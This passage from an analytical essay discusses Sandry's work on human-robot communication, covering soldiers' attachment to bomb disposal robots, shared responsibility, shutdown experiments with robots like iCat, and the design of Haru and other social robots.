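Her other example in the article is the robots that soldiers used in Iraq and Afghanistan to disarm explosives. Sandry doesn't mention them in the book's chapter abstracts, though they would fit in chapter 7, which is partly about long-term relations with robots outside laboratories and art installations. The main models, PackBot and Talon, are machinelike. An operator steers them by radio with something like a game controller. On their own, they can do little more than right themselves after a fall and retrace their route if they lose contact.

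Soldiers nevertheless gave them names and genders and spoke of them as brave. One robot, Sgt. Talon, had a reputation for reliability and had kept working after explosions right in front of it. The one time it broke down, a bomb destroyed the replacement the team sent in. One team member suggested that Sgt. Talon had shut down "because he knew something bad would happen".

Sandry explains this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's term "small behaviors", meaning the glances, gestures and changes of position that people constantly make, deliberately or not. Others take them as signs of what a person is attending to and how involved they are. A bomb disposal robot moves its arm and turns its camera, and it also has quirks caused by worn parts, heat, dust or a poor radio signal. A soldier who works with the same robot for months learns these quirks and may start to think of them as a personality.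 For example, a robot that pauses at doorways because of a bad connection could get a reputation for being cautious.

The staff who repaired the robots were less attached to them than the soldiers, who wanted their own robot back instead of a new one. One repairer said a damaged robot was "starting to look alive again", but the staff accepted that some were beyond repair. Sandry also found a few Reddit comments about robots whose quirks annoyed their teams, so quirks don't always lead to affection.

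These robots are weaker evidence of communication than AUR because an operator controlled nearly everything they did. Many of the gestures that onlookers interpreted were the operator's. Sandry concedes that when such a team becomes more fluent, it is mostly because the operator has got used to how one machine behaves. Drivers get used to a particular car in the same way. Her argument is partly about the future, when robots will make more of their own decisions and the people working with them will have to know when to rely on them.

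Ian Roderick, whose work Sandry discusses, studied news reports and press releases from the US Department of Defense. He argued instead that people treat these robots as agents because the robots save people from injury and death. On his account, nobody has to believe, even vaguely, that the robots act for themselves. Sandry agrees that saving lives matters a great deal, and quotes a soldier who wanted his robot repaired because it "saved our butts on many occasions". But she replies that soldiers' own words also show anthropomorphism.

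The two explanations are compatible, and Sandry's reply seems right. A soldier might treasure a helmet that stopped a bullet, but would be unlikely to say that the helmet had known the bullet was coming. However, her evidence, like Roderick's, comes largely from journalism, and reporters are more likely to write about a robot said to have a sixth sense than about one that worked normally.

### Whether attachment gets in the way

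For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), Julie Carpenter studied how US military bomb disposal personnel interacted with their robots, and especially how they felt about them. According to PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), she interviewed 23 people, who often gave the robots names and genders and showed a kind of empathy for them.

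Carpenter's findings fit the idea of tempered anthropomorphism quite well. In *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview for the Center for the Study of the Drone, she said that training with particular models had made the soldiers very aware of what the robots could and couldn't do. The soldiers still treated them in humanlike or animal-like ways. This supports Sandry better than the press stories do, because Carpenter asked about ordinary working life.

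Carpenter also wanted to know whether attachment might affect soldiers' decisions. For example, a team might keep a favourite robot out of a dangerous job even when it was the best one to send, and perhaps put a person at risk instead. The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that soldiers told her their attachment didn't affect their performance, though they acknowledged feeling frustration, anger and even sadness.

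Sandry answers that there was no evidence of teams holding robots back, and that a personal relationship with a robot helps people work with it fluently. She compares the robots with dogs and human soldiers, whom armies also send into danger despite strong attachments to them. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because few professionals would tell an interviewer that fondness for a machine had affected a mission, and some might not realise that it had. Records of which robots teams sent on which jobs would be a better test. In the meantime, an army could get much of the benefit Sandry describes and avoid some of the risk by letting each operator practise with several robots.

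### Agency and responsibility

It is hard to say what kind of thing a remotely controlled machine is if soldiers can treat it as a teammate. In the sixth chapter, *Humans, Animals and Machines* (Sandry, 2015), Sandry argues that the boundaries between the three are increasingly blurred but still meaningful. She assigns agency according to what something does in a situation, while recognising that human and non-human activities differ. On this account, AUR would have agency because its double-take can change what the person does next, whether or not it is intentional.

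In her post on the chapter, Sandry says she thinks it is better to regard animals and robots as at least somewhat like people than as things. But she admits that, more than a year after the book came out, she was still struggling to describe them as agents without losing sight of their absolute differences. Part of the trouble may be that agency, in the sense of changing what happens in a room, is very common and extends even to thermostats, which hardly anyone would call colleagues.

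In chapter 7 Sandry applies the idea to responsibility, using the work of the communication scholar François Cooren. Cooren thinks recognising every form of agency lets people discuss ethics and responsibility practically. Sandry takes from him the idea that responsibility can belong to a system instead of one individual. She says relations between people and robots are always unequal, but the balance can shift with the situation if the person trusts and respects the robot. For example, a person working with AUR decides where the light should go, but might briefly let the lamp lead after a double-take.

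Sharing responsibility in this way would help an inquiry find out why a job went wrong. If a bomb disposal robot stalled and a soldier got hurt, an inquiry that looked only at the operator might miss a faulty repair or a bad decision about which robot to send. Sharing responsibility is less helpful for deciding who should answer for the injury, because a robot can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its rank. The people involved still have to divide the blame among themselves, and some may be tempted to put part of it on the machine. In a later conference abstract, *Virtuous human-robot assemblages*, Sandry writes that temporary combinations of people and robots need to be virtuous, along with the systems and institutions around them. That includes at least the people who bought, repaired and deployed the robot, as well as its operator.

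## How the book was received and what later work adds

*Robots and Communication* seems to have had few reviewers. Cate Dowd reviewed it in 2016 for *Communication Research and Practice*. In passages the publisher quotes, Dowd says the book explains well how art and robotics intersect, and that its clear definitions should help several disciplines. She also found its discussion of cyborgs brief. Because cyborgs combine person and machine, a book about blurred boundaries could have said more about them, but Sandry's main examples involve separate partners. In the abstract of her later talk on virtuous assemblages, Sandry treats the cyborg as a less flexible way to think about people who work closely with robots.

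Robert Craig, whose grouping of communication theories the book relies on, called it "fascinating" and "insightful" in an endorsement. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so his praise shows little about what other scholars thought. But he also wrote that people's deep differences from robots enrich communication even when the robots are humanoid. If he is right, even a humanlike robot could be a worthwhile other, and Sandry's real complaint is about designers who hide the difference.

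### Uptake among researchers

The best evidence that robotics researchers have used the book is a paper from Vienna, *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi, 2021). It reviews the models that researchers use to describe exchanges between people and robots. Many are symmetric, meaning they give both parties the same components and abilities. The paper proposes an asymmetric model instead, and cites Sandry for the view that the asymmetry can be useful. It also repeats her warning that stressing what people and robots share could lead us to think of people as computers.

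Frijns and colleagues only partly follow Sandry. Their model builds on one by Kincaid, in which communicators converge on a mutual understanding without ever fully reaching it, and they define communication with robots partly as reducing uncertainty. Much of their interest in difference is practical, since they want designers to prevent the failures that occur when someone expects a robot to understand as much as a person would. They take the idea of otherness from the philosopher Don Ihde, who used "quasi-other" for a technology that people encounter as something between an object and a living other. They also add that a robot remains under outside control. This usefully extends Sandry's scenes of one visitor and one machine, because a company that can change a robot's behaviour overnight also takes part in the exchange.

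Frijns and colleagues describe two other positions that count against Sandry, though they present neither as a reply to her. Krämer and colleagues argued in 2012 that there is no real alternative to theories of human interaction, because people will expect a robot to communicate in ways they already know. Sandry can answer this fairly easily, since she keeps those theories and adds to them. Seibt's objection is harder to answer. She thinks it is inaccurate to describe robots with words that imply intentions, and that a robot could truly "work with" someone only if it could experience doing so. A robot might at most imitate or approximate communication. If communication is an experience of otherness, only the person in Sandry's examples seems to have that experience.

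Sandry has also contributed to human-machine communication, a field that studies machines as communicators and not just as channels between people. Andrea Guzman edited the 2018 collection that includes Sandry's chapter on the off-switch. In *Rethinking Communication between Humans and Social Robots* (2024), a chapter in a handbook co-edited by Autumn Edwards, Guzman examines how ideas about human communication have shaped the design of social robots. Sandry asks much the same question, but that doesn't show that either scholar influenced the other.

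### Gunkel's question

David Gunkel also draws on Levinas, and he edited the journal section in which Sandry's *Creative collaborations with machines* (2017) appeared. Her article extended the face to face to people who make art with machines, whereas Gunkel asks "who or what deserves ethical consideration", which he calls a persistent challenge of moral decision-making (Gunkel, 2022). In an earlier paper, he complained that writers on care robots discuss what the machines do for patients but mostly leave out the machines' own moral standing. According to Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*, his 2018 book uses Levinas to interrupt the chain of associations from human resemblance to personhood and rights.

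Gunkel therefore rejects resemblance as a test for moral concern, as Sandry does for communication. Suppose a robot begs someone not to switch it off, and the person hesitates. Gunkel would ask whether the person owes the robot anything. Sandry would ask how the robot's words and movements caused the hesitation and whether a designer should have made it beg, and both questions are worth asking even if nobody owes the robot anything.

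The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is close to both of them. Frijns and colleagues explain that he calls robots "quasi-others" because they appear to people as social actors. Sandry could agree with that much, but he also asks what follows morally. Schröder links him to a "relational turn" in the ethics of animals and machines, which considers how people relate to a being as well as what it is. The subtitle of *Should Robots Have Standing?*, an editorial by Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022), refers to the moral and legal status of social robots.

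### Switching a robot off

Sandry's own example of a pleading robot is iCat, from a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues that she analyses in her chapter on the off-switch. People played Mastermind, a colour-guessing game, in a team with iCat, which had an expressive face. An experimenter controlled the robot and made it either agreeable or disagreeable, and either more or less intelligent. Afterwards the experimenter asked each player to switch iCat off, saying this would permanently erase its memory and personality. iCat begged to stay on, and its voice slowed as the player turned the dial. Everyone switched it off, but many hesitated first, especially those whose iCat had been clever and agreeable. Sandry wonders whether, in a house fire, the owner of a home robot would remember that its personality was safely stored online.

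Sandry finds Jibo, a home robot from Kismet's designer Breazeal, a harder case. It looks rather like a lamp, with a screen that usually shows a single round eye. Yet it told jokes and gave a different answer each day when asked what it had dreamt, and its promotional video called it "one of the family". A member of the design team said they wanted to remind people that Jibo was a robot, but Sandry doubts that its slightly mechanical voice would be enough of a reminder. She prefers TARS, the slab-shaped robot in the 2014 film *Interstellar*. TARS jokes with its crew, but a light shows when it is joking, and the pilot can turn its humour down from 100 to 75 percent.

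The example of Jibo weakens one of Sandry's earlier claims. In her 2015 article, she claimed that a machinelike form would keep anthropomorphism "tempered". In the chapter, she still thinks such a form may help, but concludes that robots of any form should communicate clearly that they are machines. She adds that a well-designed robot should not appear able to die, unless its death is part of the point, as with a Tamagotchi. This makes form only one of several ways to remind people that they are dealing with a machine, since a humanlike robot could also have a light that signals jokes and a humour setting.

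A recent experiment suggests that she was right to want more than a machinelike form. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm, which nodded and leaned in as if it were interested. Each student then switched it off. For half of them, all the arm's motors cut out at once, as a robot's motors usually do, and it collapsed. For the others, it slowly folded itself up first. Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", while 17 of the 20 who saw the slow shutdown used neutral terms such as "going to sleep".

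These numbers may exaggerate how alive the arm seemed. An animator had helped to design its attentive movements, and people also say that a phone has died without thinking it was alive. Oberlender and Erel counted every participant as anthropomorphising the shutdown, including one who said that the arm "gently returned to its place". Still, 11 of the students who saw the collapse described a negative reaction, and one called it "tragic", a word people would rarely use about a phone.

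The gentler shutdown also reveals a problem with Sandry's advice, because a designer who tries to stop a robot from seeming to die might make it seem more alive. This shutdown removed most of the talk of death, but the students who saw it rated the arm as more animate (3.09 compared with 2.68) and more intelligent (3.61 compared with 3.05).

### Haru

Sandry later worked on a robot with two researchers from the Honda Research Institute Japan, part of the company whose ASIMO she had used as an example of humanlike design. *Art, Design and Communication Theory in Creating the Communicative Social Robot ‘Haru’* (Sandry, Gomez and Nakamura, 2021) analyses the design of this small tabletop robot. Haru has no limbs. Its two eyes are screens that can tilt, rotate and move in and out, and it has coloured lights for eyebrows and a mouth. The design team showed volunteers early sketches and asked them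 to act out emotions, both as themselves and as they imagined Haru would, then used these performances to design the robot's expressions.

Haru's form only partly fits the book's thesis. The designers wanted to avoid a literal human or animal shape, but they also wanted an "anthropomorphic" robot, and Sandry and colleagues admit that Haru is one. Like Kismet, Haru is a caricature whose emotions people can read at a glance. Gomez, Nakamura and others had already published the hardware design in 2018 without Sandry as an author, so she may have had little say in it.

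In the article, Sandry and colleagues look for otherness mainly in how Haru might behave. They prefer the Japanese word *kawaii* to "cute" because it also suggests something playful and inquisitive that can catch people off guard. They point out that Haru can express with its eyes and neck what a person might express with hands, arms and shoulders. They also want Haru to have its own story, told partly through a virtual world that it projects onto a nearby surface. The projection would fade and blur when Haru turned to a person, making clear where its attention was.

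In this version of the argument, a team can add otherness to a robot with a familiar face. Sandry and colleagues quote Caudwell and Lacey, who suggest that home robots need a sense of otherness, "real or simulated", to reduce the power that cuteness gives their owners over them. This may be good design, but Levinas hardly meant an otherness planned by a team. The virtual world also conflicts with the chapter on the off-switch, where Sandry argued that robots should make it clear they are machines. The projection is meant to reinforce the sense that Haru is somehow "alive".

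One planned use might work in the opposite direction. A person far away could speak through Haru and control its expressions, after which Haru would go back to being itself. Sandry and colleagues treat this change as a problem to handle gracefully, but it could also usefully remind people that Haru is a machine, because a caller can't take control of a person's or a pet's body.

Sandry and colleagues report no results from users, so it remains unclear whether surprise holds people's interest longer than cuteness. They propose autoethnography, in which a researcher lives or works with Haru for days, weeks or months and writes a detailed account. This would address the question about long-term interest that Sandry raised in 2015. However, a researcher who knows what Haru is supposed to do may be more patient with it than an ordinary owner.

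### Comparing faces, voices and bodies

A 2026 experiment tested whether people prefer robots whose emotions they can read easily. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that placed virtual faces on Qoobo, a robotic cushion with a swinging tail. The faces were animal-like, robot-like, emoji-style, anime-style or eyes alone. The sounds were cat noises, human vocal sounds, electronic noises, music or "animalese", the nonsense speech in the game *Animal Crossing*. Volunteers ranked each combination by how clearly it expressed an emotion, how much empathy they felt for the robot and how appropriate it seemed.

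The volunteers liked animal-like faces and sounds, which matched Qoobo's body, and ranked anime-like faces just as highly. They found human sounds easier to read than animal sounds but liked them less. They also said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, yet this had little influence on which designs they preferred. These results fit poorly with the idea that a robot becomes more appealing as its signals become clearer, and they agree with Sandry's criticism of the transmission view.

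The experiment gives much less support to Sandry's preference for machinelike robots. Faces did better than sounds at creating a connection, and the popular anime faces were caricatures, like Kismet's. Every version had the same animal-like cushion for a body. Volunteers judged the robot without working on a task with it, so we can't tell from their rankings which design would make a good partner in the kind of work people do with AUR, the robotic desk lamp.

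Children also seem able to relate to an animal-like robot that is hard to classify. In *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025), children preferred Qoobo to MiRo, another animal-like robot, by 14 votes to 10, a margin too small to mean much. They compared both robots to various pets, including their own, and seemed willing to treat them as unusual animals, although the educators had thought they would struggle to relate the robots to pets because neither resembled a particular mammal. Before these studies, Stock's *Pleased to meet you* (2023) reported research in which people saw animal-like robots as the warmest and friendliest kind. But these robots, like the hungry blimps, may appeal to people because of what is familiar about them.

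Having a body of some kind may matter more than its shape. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) compared a physical robot with a voice-only agent, both for pointing students to information and for listening to them. Disabled students saw the physical robot as more understanding. This gives designers a reason to offer more than a voice, but it doesn't settle Sandry's objection that voice interfaces exclude people who don't speak, because a student who has no way to answer a robot can't use it, however understanding it seems.

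As in Hoffman's experiment with AUR, nobody in these studies did the same job with robots of different forms. A fair comparison would need robots with similar abilities. Otherwise, a machinelike robot might do better only because it was faster or more accurate.

### The case for humanoid robots

In her interview for The Future Of, Sandry said that most people who want humanlike robots give ease of communication as the reason. She was describing a general attitude and did not say which companies she had in mind. One of her examples was Google Duplex, which phoned restaurants and said "um" and "ah" like a human caller. Google partly backtracked after critics objected that the people it called should know they were talking to a machine. Sandry asked whether anyone really wants a machine to talk like that when it could be more direct and precise.

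Sandry's criticism does not apply equally to every maker of humanoid robots. A company might choose legs and hands because they suit stairs and tools, as Asimov argued. To show that this company is wrong, someone would have to compare the cost and reliability of its robot with those of a machine on wheels. Experiments on empathy or trust can't show this. Her argument about communication becomes relevant if the company also gives the robot a face or a chatty voice because it thinks people will otherwise find the robot hard to deal with.
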